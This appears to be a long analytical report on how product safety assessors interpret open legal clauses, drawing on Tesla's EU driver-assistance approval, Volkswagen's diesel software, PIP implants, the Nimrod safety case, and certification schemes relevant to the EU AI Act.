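Not all other authorities shared RDW's view. In June, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). The French transport minister refused the system in July (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*). But by early October, seven countries, including Belgium and Denmark, had followed the Netherlands. The German transport minister also supported fast approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), assessed the system with particular attention to Finnish conditions, and Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reported the country's approval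 in November.

RDW has accepted two different speed margins under the same legal test, which shows how much "equivalent" safety can cover. The version it first approved could travel up to 50% above the posted limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. After pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla reduced the margin to 10%, or 33 km/h in the same zone. It also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the lower margin in early November.

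The member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving system across the EU. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. France now intends to vote in favour and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they could almost have blocked the system by themselves. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

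France's change of position is not good evidence of inconsistency, because Tesla changed the system in the meantime. The difference between the Dutch and Swedish authorities in June is better evidence, since Tesla had not yet reduced the speed margin. But RDW, the Dutch authority, had to decide on an application, while the Swedish authority was advising on a vote and could ask for a better product.

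There is also no proof that Tesla went to RDW in the hope of lenient treatment. RDW had approved Tesla's cars for years, which is an ordinary reason to return to it. However, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The pressure may not have worked, but the emails show that a public authority also has to deal with a customer who wants a quicker and cheaper assessment.

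In April, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected that one national approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also criticised the committee for meeting behind closed doors. But the need for a vote gave other countries the leverage to obtain a lower speed margin and stricter monitoring. An ordinary type approval requires no vote, so under that procedure the first authority's interpretation would have applied throughout the EU from the start.

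### What discourages leniency, and good reasons to choose

An assessor has a reputation to protect, because a hospital may prefer a device certified by a notified body known to be strict, and a manufacturer may pay more for that body's certificate. But this incentive works only if buyers can tell strict bodies from lenient ones, which is difficult while assessment reports are confidential. It also does little to restrain a firm that only wants legal permission to sell.

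Assessors can also face claims for damages. In 2021 a French appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the defective PIP breast implants, had been negligent. Such cases usually come years after the certificate, and a claimant has to show that the assessor fell short of its duties. That is harder if the assessor can defend its interpretation of an open clause.

National authorities can suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, which would end its business in that field. Suppose lenient decisions bring a body an extra €200,000 a year, and losing its designation would cost it €10 million. If the body considers only money, the threat deters it only if leniency raises its yearly chance of losing the designation by more than 2 percentage points. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common. In 2010, New York carried out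 nearly 7,000 inspections of its testing stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues still found signs of leniency in data that include that year.

Firms also have legitimate reasons to choose their assessor. A notified body that has assessed many radiology programs is more likely to notice that a test sample contains too few small tumours. If an authority assigned files at random among all notified bodies, it might send the file for a surgical robot to a body that mainly assesses hearing aids. It could instead choose at random among the bodies with the right expertise, but for some products there may be only one or two.

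Waiting time is another good reason to choose one assessor over another, especially for a start-up that could run out of money before it gets a certificate. But a notified body that asks fewer questions will usually finish sooner, so a firm that chooses the fastest assessor may end up with a lenient one without meaning to.

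## Does interpretive latitude let weak safety arguments pass?

Interpretive latitude can let weak safety arguments pass, but the only well-documented case that clearly fits concerns exhaust emissions. In 2016 Germany's vehicle authority knowingly approved diesel software that weakened pollution controls in ordinary weather, relying on a reading of the law that the EU's highest court later rejected. Fraud or careless review explains more of the better-known failures in medical and military assessment than wording open to interpretation does. Reviewers also miss many flaws that have nothing to do with how a clause is worded.

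### Four conditions

An assessor may accept a weak argument because the firm lied, because the assessor lacked the skill to see the flaw, or because nobody supplied the relevant evidence. Latitude is a convincing explanation only if four conditions hold:

- The clause allowed more than one reasonable reading.
- The argument fails on a stricter reasonable reading.
- The assessor accepted it on a more lenient one.
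- Later evidence showed that the argument was unsound.

Suppose the provider of the CV sorter approves it for recruiting nurses because the sorter agreed with recruiters on 91% of sales applications. "An appropriate level of accuracy" can mean accuracy on a sample the provider chose or on the customer's own applicants, and the argument fails on the second reading. If the hospital later finds that the sorter rejects a third of suitable nurses, all four conditions hold, unless the provider invented the 91% figure, in which case the cause is fraud.

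The test will miss some cases because evidence against a product can emerge only if someone investigates it, and many files stay confidential. The test also can't show how often weak arguments pass. So far it can't apply to an assessment under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because those requirements aren't compulsory yet.

The table applies the test to Volkswagen's diesel software, two hoaxes that journalists used to test notified bodies, the PIP breast implants, and the safety file of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

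| Case | Open clause | Fails a stricter reading | Accepted on a lenient reading | Evidence that it was unsound | Other main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's original software | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Concealment |
| Volkswagen's replacement software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for mild weather | Weak enforcement |
| Fake hip | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, from the real hip it copied | Lack of skill or commercial interest |
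| Fake mesh | Yes | Yes | Possibly | None from use | Invented evidence |
| PIP implants | Only on how hard to look | Yes | No | Yes | Fraud |
| Nimrod | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Careless review |

### Diesel engines in cool weather

Many diesel cars send part of their exhaust back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides. A 2007 EU regulation bans "defeat devices", which are design features that make such emission controls less effective in normal use. *GSMB Invest* (2022), a Court of Justice of the European Union judgment about a Volkswagen van, quotes the main exception, which allows a defeat device if the need for it is "justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for the vehicle's safe operation.

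A carmaker that relied on this exception therefore needed a safety argument of sorts. The German government argued before the Court that if the air is too cold or too hot, deposits can form and jam the valve that controls the returning exhaust. The engine may then lose power without warning, perhaps while the driver is overtaking. To prevent this, the software reduces recirculation outside a range of temperatures known as a temperature window.

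Nearly all carmakers used the exceptions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017). Some switched emission controls off below 17°C, close to the temperature range of the official laboratory test. American tests covered temperatures from −7 to 35°C.

Interpretive latitude explains little of what happened before September 2015. Carmakers had to describe how recirculation worked at low temperatures, but until April 2016 they didn't have to disclose or justify the rest of their emission strategies, and no authority asked them to. *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) records that Volkswagen did not tell the German authority, the KBA, about its original software, which recognised the laboratory test. The KBA therefore never saw an argument for the software that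 it could have read leniently.

In October 2015 the KBA ordered Volkswagen to remove the device, and Volkswagen updated the software. In the Golf model at issue, the new version stopped exhaust gas recirculation below −9°C, ran it at 85% between −9 and 11°C, and restored it fully only above 15°C. Germany's average temperature in 2018 was 10.4°C, so the software reduced recirculation at the average temperature. The KBA knew about the temperature window, considered it lawful and authorised the update on 20 June 2016.

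Other authorities were similarly lenient. Gieseke and Gerbrandy report that seven countries ran extra tests after the scandal. When a car behaved oddly, its maker usually said that this protected the engine, and in most cases the authorities did not find a breach. In the French tests, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their emission limit outside the laboratory.

### How the Court narrowed the exception

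In judgments of December 2020 and July 2022, the Court chose the stricter reading of the main disputed terms. The lenient readings below come from the German government, the dealer who sold the van, or both.

| Disputed term | Lenient reading | The Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" use | The conditions of the laboratory test | Real driving conditions that are usual in the EU |
| "Damage" | Not only sudden events | Sudden and exceptional damage, but not clogging or ageing |
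| "Need" | Depends on the usual technology of the time and on carmakers' costs | Exists only if no other technical solution could avoid an immediate danger |

The German government pointed out that neither the English word "damage" nor its German equivalent implies anything sudden. The Court of Justice of the European Union conceded that the words need not imply this, but relied on the purpose of the law. It reasoned that the ban would have almost no effect if carmakers could weaken emission controls merely to keep an engine from clogging. The Court also ruled out any device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions, though it acknowledged that the exception does not formally contain this limit.

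The argument fails on the stricter reading in these judgments, but that doesn't show the engineering was wrong, since a court can narrow an exception for purely legal reasons. Recirculation systems can clog in severe cold, but experts told the parliamentary inquiry that extra measures could quickly have kept them working down to about 0°C. Several carmakers widened their temperature ranges after the scandal. The argument was therefore reasonable in freezing weather but not in mild weather.

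In June 2016 the Commission and most member states' transport ministers considered the exceptions clear and blamed poor enforcement. This is a good objection to blaming latitude, because before 2015 no carmaker or member state had asked what the exceptions meant, which suggests that uncertainty about the wording had not troubled anyone much.

But the Commission's own research centre had warned in 2013 that the exceptions left room for interpretation. The Commission was also supposed to adopt detailed requirements for applying them but had not. National authorities then reached different conclusions about the same cars. The KBA alleged that certain Fiat Chrysler vehicles contained a prohibited device, while the Italian authority that had approved them disagreed. National loyalty could explain part of that dispute, but an authority can follow its loyalties more easily when the text supports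 either answer. The clause seems to have been open to interpretation, and enforcement was also weak.

### After the judgments

The stricter reading was still open to dispute. Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022) reports Volkswagen's claim that the July 2022 judgment confirmed its temperature windows were lawful. The company said its windows began at an outside temperature of 10°C, not 15°C. In a country with an average temperature of about 10°C, that difference could decide whether a device operates for "most of the year".

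Overturning the KBA's decision also took a long time. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, sued in 2018, but German law gave associations no right to challenge the approval of a product. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they must have that right. The administrative court in Schleswig declared the KBA's permission void in 2023, according to Clean Energy Wire. Deutsche Umwelthilfe told reporters that the court later overturned the KBA's clearance for 62 older diesel models (TopAuto's *VW loses court battle over diesel scandal*). A higher court upheld the first ruling in September 2025, more than nine years after the approval, and Volkswagen said it would appeal again (Digital Journal's *Volkswagen to take Dieselgate case to federal court*).

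Courts have differed over whether an approval protects the carmaker from claims for damages. Landgericht Passau (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, dismissed a car owner's claim. An editor's summary of the decision says that a carmaker isn't even negligent if the KBA examined its vehicles and raised no objection. But in a case about Volkswagen, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an approval does not exempt a manufacturer from liability for an unlawful device. Its press release, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025), adds that an approval doesn't necessarily mean the authority agreed that the device was lawful. For other products too, firms would have one more reason to seek a lenient verdict if it also shielded them from damages.

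The diesel case meets all four conditions, but it concerns an emissions rule. Nitrogen oxides slightly harm many people's health, and nobody can trace an illness to one car. An authority may be more cautious about a braking system or an implant, where it can expect to hear about individual victims. The case shows that assessors can accept a weak technical argument because a clause is open to interpretation, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so when a product could kill its user.

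### The fake hip and the mandarin net

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a Chinese manufacturer of a metal-on-metal hip implant. They modelled the implant on the DePuy ASR, which its maker had recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. About 13% of patients with one version of the ASR needed one within five years. Deborah Cohen reported in the *BMJ* that a Czech notified body still responded favourably to the design.

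The law at the time contained an open clause requiring a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits. Evidence against this design already existed, so a stricter reviewer could have refused it without waiting for patients to be harmed. It is unclear why the notified body responded as it did. It may have interpreted acceptable risk generously, failed to recognise a notorious design, or wanted the business. The journalists were also looking for lenient assessors, and the exercise ended without a certificate, so it doesn't show how a typical body would have acted.

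In the other hoax, Jet Schouten, a Dutch journalist, presented the net from a bag of mandarins as a mesh for supporting pelvic organs and put together a file for it. Three notified bodies gave encouraging answers, according to the *Implant Files*, a 2018 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, but again nobody issued a certificate.

The mesh case is weaker evidence about latitude than the hip case. A reviewer could have rejected the hip by comparing its design with a public recall, whereas the mesh file described a medical product that did not exist. A more precise definition of "sufficient clinical evidence" would not have stopped the mesh hoax, because someone who invents evidence can invent enough to meet the definition. A reviewer who requested a sample and had it tested in a laboratory would probably have found the problem quickly.

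### PIP and the limits of an audit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that its certificate did not cover. PIP hid this from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance. The French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010, and a court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

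No reasonable reading of the law would have allowed the industrial gel, so latitude was not the main cause, but it did affect how closely the auditors had to look. The Directive then in force allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits but didn't require them. In 2017 the Court of Justice confirmed that notified bodies had no general duty to make such visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

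A stricter body could have visited unannounced and compared the firm's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland's choice to announce its visits was defensible under the text, but it made the fraud easier to hide. In *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, Niemiec notes that the Commission responded to the scandal in 2013 by issuing two documents on notified bodies. Unannounced audits had been left to each body's discretion, but one of the documents recommended at least one every three years.

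### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most likely because escaped fuel had reached a very hot air pipe. All 14 people on board died.

The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out a safety argument and its evidence. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not told the ministry how many. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The people involved had largely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years.

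The applicable rules left room for interpretation by requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, but no reasonable reading of that phrase covers a file in which most hazards are unresolved. The reviewers never examined the argument properly, so they didn't pass it by interpreting the rules leniently. More precise wording would have helped only if someone had compared the file with it.

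Lack of access to evidence also played a part, because the Ministry didn't know how many hazards BAE had left open. An assessor in that position can ask for the missing figures, which outsiders usually can't do, although this may be changing for diesel cars. On 27 November 2026, Deutsche Umwelthilfe welcomed the Schleswig court's dismissal of a lawsuit by Mercedes and said that documents about defeat devices must now be made available. The association had asked for disclosure on more than 120 models.

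### Why a complete file can hide a weak argument

Many assessments mainly check that the firm has produced every document a standard requires. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that this leaves out the reasoning that connects the required steps to safety. When a firm derives an integrity level and applies the measures listed for it, an auditor can check the result of each step. But the standard doesn't explain why these results add up to a safe product, and the reasoning depends on assumptions its drafters made years earlier.

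One such assumption is that safety functions are simple. A light barrier, for example, stops a machine whenever someone breaks the beam. A mobile robot in an open work yard may have to steer around a cyclist, which means predicting where the cyclist will go. If the engineers never thought of cyclists, they can still complete the hazard analysis, test reports and design reviews. The auditor will find every document in place even though the robot may hit a cyclist.

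Adler and Klaes also compare the reliability that standards call for with what machine learning achieves. At SIL 4, the highest level in IEC 61508, a safety function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks, they say, typically make one error in 10 to 1,000 cases, even after developers apply many of the usual measures. The best of these models would therefore fail at least ten times as often as SIL 4 allows. But engineers apply the SIL targets only to random hardware faults, and the standards contain no measure of how well the prescribed software methods work. A file can therefore be complete without showing this shortfall.

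This is a different problem from an open clause, because the auditor may have applied the tables exactly as written. The QM rating for hands-off driving near a motorway had the same weakness, since it followed correctly from the table but the hazard could still cause harm.

Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases, which set out the claims, the evidence, the assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. If a robot uses an infrared camera to detect workers, for example, the argument should state that their body heat must be visible through their clothes. An assessor can then ask about thick winter jackets. The Nimrod file was also an assurance case, so writing out the argument does not guarantee that an assessor will challenge it.

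### Flaws in written arguments

In a 2006 paper, William Greenwell and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety arguments, mainly from air traffic management and nuclear waste disposal. They found several kinds of fallacy, including hasty generalisation, omission of key evidence and reasons that did not support the conclusion. They compiled a taxonomy from these and from general lists of fallacies to help engineers and reviewers. Their findings show that professionally prepared safety arguments can contain basic errors of logic, but not that the systems were dangerous, because a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion.

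Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. A notified body can in principle do this for the manufacturer. Under internal control, nobody outside the manufacturer does it before the sale, and the manufacturer has good reason to hope for a favourable result.

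For self-driving cars, Philip Koopman and colleagues described a number of common faults in 2019. Three of them are easy to find in a file if the reader knows what to look for:

- **Too little driving.** A firm may point out that its cars have driven a million miles without a fatal crash. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car several times more dangerous than a human driver would probably have the same clean record. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, the firm would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.
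- **Data from careful humans.** A firm may test its software on recordings of human driving. These contain few of the dangerous situations that good drivers avoid, but the software may get into them.
- **The wrong standard.** A firm may claim that its car is safe because it complies with ISO 26262, although that standard covers only malfunctions.

Open wording makes weak safety arguments easier to defend. If a clause requires "sufficient" testing, the firm can call a million miles sufficient, and an assessor who disagrees must explain why. An assessor who doesn't know the statistics may not disagree at all. That mistake comes from a lack of skill, and a stricter assessor could have prevented it under the same clause.

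### How many flaws reviewers find

There seems to be no published experiment in which notified bodies reviewed safety files with deliberate flaws. The nearest comparison is probably peer review at medical journals. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper. Training made little difference, and the average for the third paper was only 3.0.

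At that rate a reviewer finds about 29% of major flaws. If reviewers worked independently and every flaw were equally easy to find, two together would find about half and three would find nearly two thirds. But some flaws are harder to find than others, so additional reviewers would help less than this.

Notified bodies probably do better, since they have more time, are paid and can question the manufacturer. But their files are also much longer than a journal article, which makes flaws harder to find. Whatever the right figure is, the experiment suggests that skilled people overlook serious problems even when they don't have to interpret a vague clause. This is consistent with the survey in which safety practitioners ranked vague standards last among the constraints on their work.

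### Precise rules that let hazards through

Precise rules have a mixed record of stopping weak safety arguments, which suggests that interpretive latitude is not the main problem. When the *Titanic* sailed in 1912, British rules required any ship above 10,000 tons to carry at least 16 lifeboats. The *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, carried 20, more than the law required, but they had room for only about half of the roughly 2,200 people on board. An inspector could count the boats and correctly find that the ship complied, because the rule did not provide for such a large ship.

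The diesel scandal involved a precise rule as well as an open one. Cars could emit no more than 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under Euro 5, and 80 under Euro 6, in a laboratory test with a fixed speed profile and a narrow temperature range. Gieseke and Gerbrandy conclude that carmakers tuned cars to pass this test. Two laboratories could have agreed on the result without either measuring what the car emitted on the road. The exception for engine protection gave carmakers a legal defence, but they needed one only because the test was so easy to predict.

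Lawmakers can also choose a precise but lenient number. When the EU introduced tests on real roads, it at first allowed new cars to emit 2.1 times the Euro 6 limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. Gieseke and Gerbrandy object that the uncertainty of the measuring equipment did not justify so high a factor, and that member states and carmakers had pressed for leniency. The weakness was in the rule itself, so no assessor could correct it by reading the text more strictly. In Gujarat, precise limits did not stop false reports.

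### What a good assessor can do with an open clause

Open wording also lets an assessor ask for evidence the drafters did not foresee. American regulators noticed that some Volkswagens emitted more when they started a test with a warm engine than with a cold one, the opposite of what an engineer would expect. They asked the company to justify its emission strategies, and that request led to Volkswagen's admission. European law did not prevent authorities from running additional tests. After the scandal, the Dutch authority RDW tested 30 vehicles, found unusual behaviour in 16 and asked their manufacturers to explain it.

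For medical devices, the Regulation gives notified bodies some of this freedom. Niemiec points out that they must consider relevant guidance and best practice even if the manufacturer does not claim to follow them. If new research shows that a radiology program often fails on images from older scanners, a notified body can ask about this at the next assessment without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. If the law listed every permitted test, the manufacturer could reply that the list does not mention older scanners.

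This advantage depends on the assessor, because the same clause lets a strict body demand a test on older scanners and a lenient body accept the product without one. The manufacturer may be able to choose which body does the assessment.

### Sound products that fail

When assessors disagree, some can also refuse sound products. Most reviewers in the insufflator interviews would have accepted non-clinical data if the Regulation had let them use their professional judgement, so the stricter readings might have delayed a useful machine without making it safer. Surgeons who can't get a new device may have to keep using an older, worse one.

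Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain weak arguments. Assessors who read the clause leniently refuse 20 of the weak files and 10 sound ones, while assessors who read it strictly refuse 45 weak files and 100 sound ones.

| Reading | Weak files accepted | Sound files refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 30 | 10 |
| Strict | 5 | 100 |

The strict reading rejects 25 more weak files but also 90 more sound ones, or 3.6 sound files for each weak one. That may be a good trade for a heart implant if patients already have reliable alternatives, and a bad one for a device that treats an otherwise fatal disease. Refused firms can often supply more evidence and apply again, so some of the 90 products would only be delayed.

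The public record covers mistaken approvals better than mistaken refusals. Journalists, courts and official inquiries investigate products that reached the market and did harm, as happened with PIP and the Nimrod. A sound product that an assessor refused usually disappears without an inquiry, and its manufacturer has little reason to publish the file.

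## What makes assessors agree, and does agreement make products safer?

Assessors seem to agree more when they look at the same kind of evidence, run the same tests and meet regularly to compare their practice. Most of the support for this comes from interviews and official reviews, because researchers have rarely had assessors review the same file before and after a reform. It is less clear that agreement makes products safer. Assessors can agree because they have dropped the checks they used to disagree about, or because they all apply a threshold that is too low.

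### Security products and aircraft software

Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, compared two schemes for certifying software. Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of IT products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards. The vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security requirements, and chooses a private laboratory to check the product against it. DO-178C is the standard aviation authorities use for aircraft software. It has five levels, from A for the most critical software to E for systems such as passenger entertainment.

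The researchers interviewed 18 people from 14 organisations, ten about Common Criteria and eight about DO-178C. Those who knew Common Criteria described clear differences between American and European practice, and said verdicts on complex products varied a lot. Those who discussed DO-178C were much more positive, and one developer saw assessors from different countries "as doing the same things".

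| | Common Criteria | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Design documents and tests of the finished product | Tests, and links between requirements and code |
| When assessors get involved | Usually after the vendor has finished the product | From early in development, with about three visits a year |
| Access to evidence | Usually anything the laboratory considers relevant | Everything in principle, but often only samples of the code |
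| How assessors stay consistent | Oversight bodies and, increasingly, fixed test lists | Position papers, yearly meetings and continuous training |

The links in the DO-178C column are called traceability. If one requirement is that the autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pulls the control column, an assessor can follow it to the lines of code that do this and to the test that checks them. Another assessor who follows the same links should find the same thing. Common Criteria instead requires the evaluator to determine that a design is "an accurate and complete instantiation" of the security requirements, which leaves the method largely to the evaluator.

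Access to evidence can't explain the whole difference. Security vendors were, if anything, more open with their source code than aircraft suppliers, but most laboratories preferred not to use it. Someone who oversaw the laboratories pointed out that an overseer without design evidence can't tell a vendor's sound argument from a wrong one.

These are perceptions, and the study did not have two assessors judge the same product. Five of the eight people interviewed about DO-178C were developers, who may see fewer disagreements than assessors do. A paper that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed also criticizes subjective audits in aviation. The industries differ too. Aircraft projects often take three to five years, which gives assessors and engineers time to agree on what a requirement means, while a security vendor may have sales that depend on the certificate.

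### What a fixed test list leaves out

The main remedy in Common Criteria has been the Protection Profile, a set of requirements for one type of product, increasingly with a fixed list of tests. The profile for web browsers includes requirements for handling cookies securely and deleting browsing data. By 2018 the American scheme accepted a product only if it conformed strictly to an approved profile. Laboratories that run the same tests have less to disagree about. The scheme's managers also hoped to cut certification time from years to months.

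Some of the consistency came from dropping source code review, which a policymaker told Ferreira and colleagues was risky for vendors, expensive for laboratories, and gave "no sense of consistency". Suppose a laboratory that reads the code has a 50% chance of finding a hidden password. Two such laboratories will disagree on half of the products that contain one. If neither reads the code, they will always agree, and both will miss the password unless one of the listed tests reveals it.

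The change may still have been worthwhile. Ferreira and colleagues think that replacing documents with tests makes verdicts more valid, and a fixed list may catch common faults that a hurried code reviewer would miss. But they did not measure whether products certified under Protection Profiles have fewer vulnerabilities. They cite a consultancy's 2014 advice that a certified product containing a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not need a new certificate. Laboratories could apply that rule consistently while the product remained open to attack.

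Assessors agree more in aviation, but that has not guaranteed valid assessments either. American regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and authorities around the world accepted it. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. The software worked as specified, but the requirements were at fault, so an assessor could have traced every one of them to the code without finding the danger.

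### Putting more of the answer in writing

Detailed rules help only if they address the point on which assessors differ. In the driverless pod workshop, severity ratings diverged after the researchers handed out rules, because the rules depended on speeds that each group had to assume.

The EU has recently adopted detailed rules for medical notified bodies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 of 4 May 2026* (2026) gives as its reason that the bodies' practices "diverge significantly", which puts manufacturers in unequal positions. Among other things, it requires a notified body to

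- collect a fixed list of information before it quotes a price, and warn the manufacturer if costs will rise by more than 10%;
- review an application and sign the contract within 30 days, audit the quality management system within 120, assess the product within 90, and issue its decision and certificate within 20.

If the audit and the product assessment run in parallel, these limits add up to 170 days. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, so the real time can be much longer, but the body may stop it at most four times during the product assessment. The body may not refuse a certificate solely because it has run out of time or pauses. These rules protect manufacturers from endless questions, but they may also lead a reviewer who has used all four pauses to let a remaining doubt go.

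Renewals had varied especially widely, with some notified bodies looking at a few documents and others nearly repeating the original assessment. The European Commission now wants notified bodies to concentrate on experience with the device since it went on sale, changes to it and the updated risk analysis. None of these rules determines how much clinical evidence is enough. Two notified bodies could quote similar prices for the fictional insufflator and finish in the same week, but one could accept bench tests while the other demanded patient data.

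Common specifications can settle such a question because they can contain numbers. The EU's specifications for HIV screening tests require the manufacturer to test samples from at least 5,000 blood donors and show that at least 99.5% of uninfected people get a negative result. Among 5,000 uninfected donors, that allows at most 25 false alarms, and two reviewers who count them should reach the same verdict. This works because laboratories can confirm who is infected and all the tests do the same job. For a CV sorter, recruiters may disagree even about which candidates are suitable.

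Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that common specifications are the Act's fallback when harmonised standards are missing or insufficient. If a common specification sets a number wrongly, the mistake applies everywhere. For example, if the Commission required scan-reading models to find 80% of diseased scans when 90% was achievable and medically important, every assessor would correctly pass a model that found 82%.

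Sector standards could be easier to correct if they came with a maintained collection of methods. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of sector guidance, benchmarks and lessons from supervised trials, to which providers could add new methods. The developer of a chest-scan model might learn there that others had problems with a certain scanner, and test for them without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. Nobody has yet tried this for the AI Act. The repository would need funding for upkeep, and someone would have to check each proposal, since a provider has a reason to suggest a test that its own product passes.

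In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) suggest collecting assessors' reasoning as well. They argue that AI assessment has plenty of metrics but few settled thresholds, so expert judgement will decide many cases. If assessors recorded how they chose each threshold, the writers of later standards could use those records. Suppose 18 of 20 assessors of similar scan models had required a sensitivity between 88% and 92%. A committee could reasonably start from 90%, provided the assessors had worked out their figures separately rather than copying the first one published.

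Buscemi and colleagues leave the choice of tests open, partly because they fear regulators will standardise too early. They also cite a review of ten years of supervised trials in finance, which found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms improved the wider system.

### Meetings and guidance

Article 38 of the AI Act requires the Commission to ensure that notified bodies for high-risk AI coordinate through a group, and each national authority must ensure that its own bodies take part. The group could discuss difficult cases and publish agreed positions, as aviation assessors do. It would not include providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems, who assess their own systems.

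Medical notified bodies already have a group of this kind, for which the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745* (2025) counts 12 meetings and three documents. A separate group of the national authorities that oversee notified bodies met 21 times and produced 29 documents. The evaluation still concludes that the greater harmonisation the law was meant to bring has "not yet been achieved", partly because authorities interpret the requirements differently and so supervise their notified bodies differently.

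More guidance has not solved the problem either. The Medical Device Coordination Group has issued over 100 documents since 2017, but only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought the documents brought legal clarity. People with complaints are more likely to answer a consultation, so the true share may be higher. The authorities also have a voluntary procedure for deciding which law applies to a borderline product or which class it belongs to. It takes 347 days on average, and few countries take part because the outcome is not binding. Nobody had used the Regulation's binding procedures by the time of the evaluation.

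Coordination has worked better where the practice was easy to observe. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the European Commission recommended in September 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers. According to its *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), only five of the 22 notified bodies inspected in the year to February 2014 had ever done so, although most of the others had contracts that allowed it. At meetings in April 2014, all 42 notified bodies present either had procedures for such visits or were finalising them. The bodies reported this themselves, and having a procedure doesn't show that they made any visits. But an authority can easily find out whether a visit took place, while it has no comparable way to check whether a reviewer has interpreted "sufficient clinical evidence" correctly.

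Many authorities need to coordinate on AI. Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments in Ireland that supervise the market for products covered by the older laws listed in Annex I, and another nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. They found it unclear how countries would coordinate their supervision of Annex III uses such as hiring.

### Authorities that inspect together

Another way to make notified bodies more alike is for authorities from several countries to inspect each one together. The Commission and the member states began doing this for medical devices in February 2013, at first voluntarily. A team of Commission staff and officials from other countries joined the national authority's inspections, so the team also reviewed the authority's own work. By May 2014 the teams had inspected notified bodies in 22 of the 23 countries that had any.

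Every inspection found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements. In about half the countries, between one and six of these were major. One notified body lost its designation, and others had to suspend some of their work or reassess every certificate they had issued. Several more closed during 2013 before any inspection of them had been announced. The most common problems were weak evidence of staff qualifications, superficial review of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and poor sampling of files for medium-risk devices. At least one national authority also had to improve its competence.

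This is good evidence that joint inspections find weak assessors. A body that barely reads the clinical evaluation threatens validity as well as agreement. The European Commission does not report whether the remaining bodies then reached more similar verdicts, because the teams inspected organisations and did not compare decisions on the same device.

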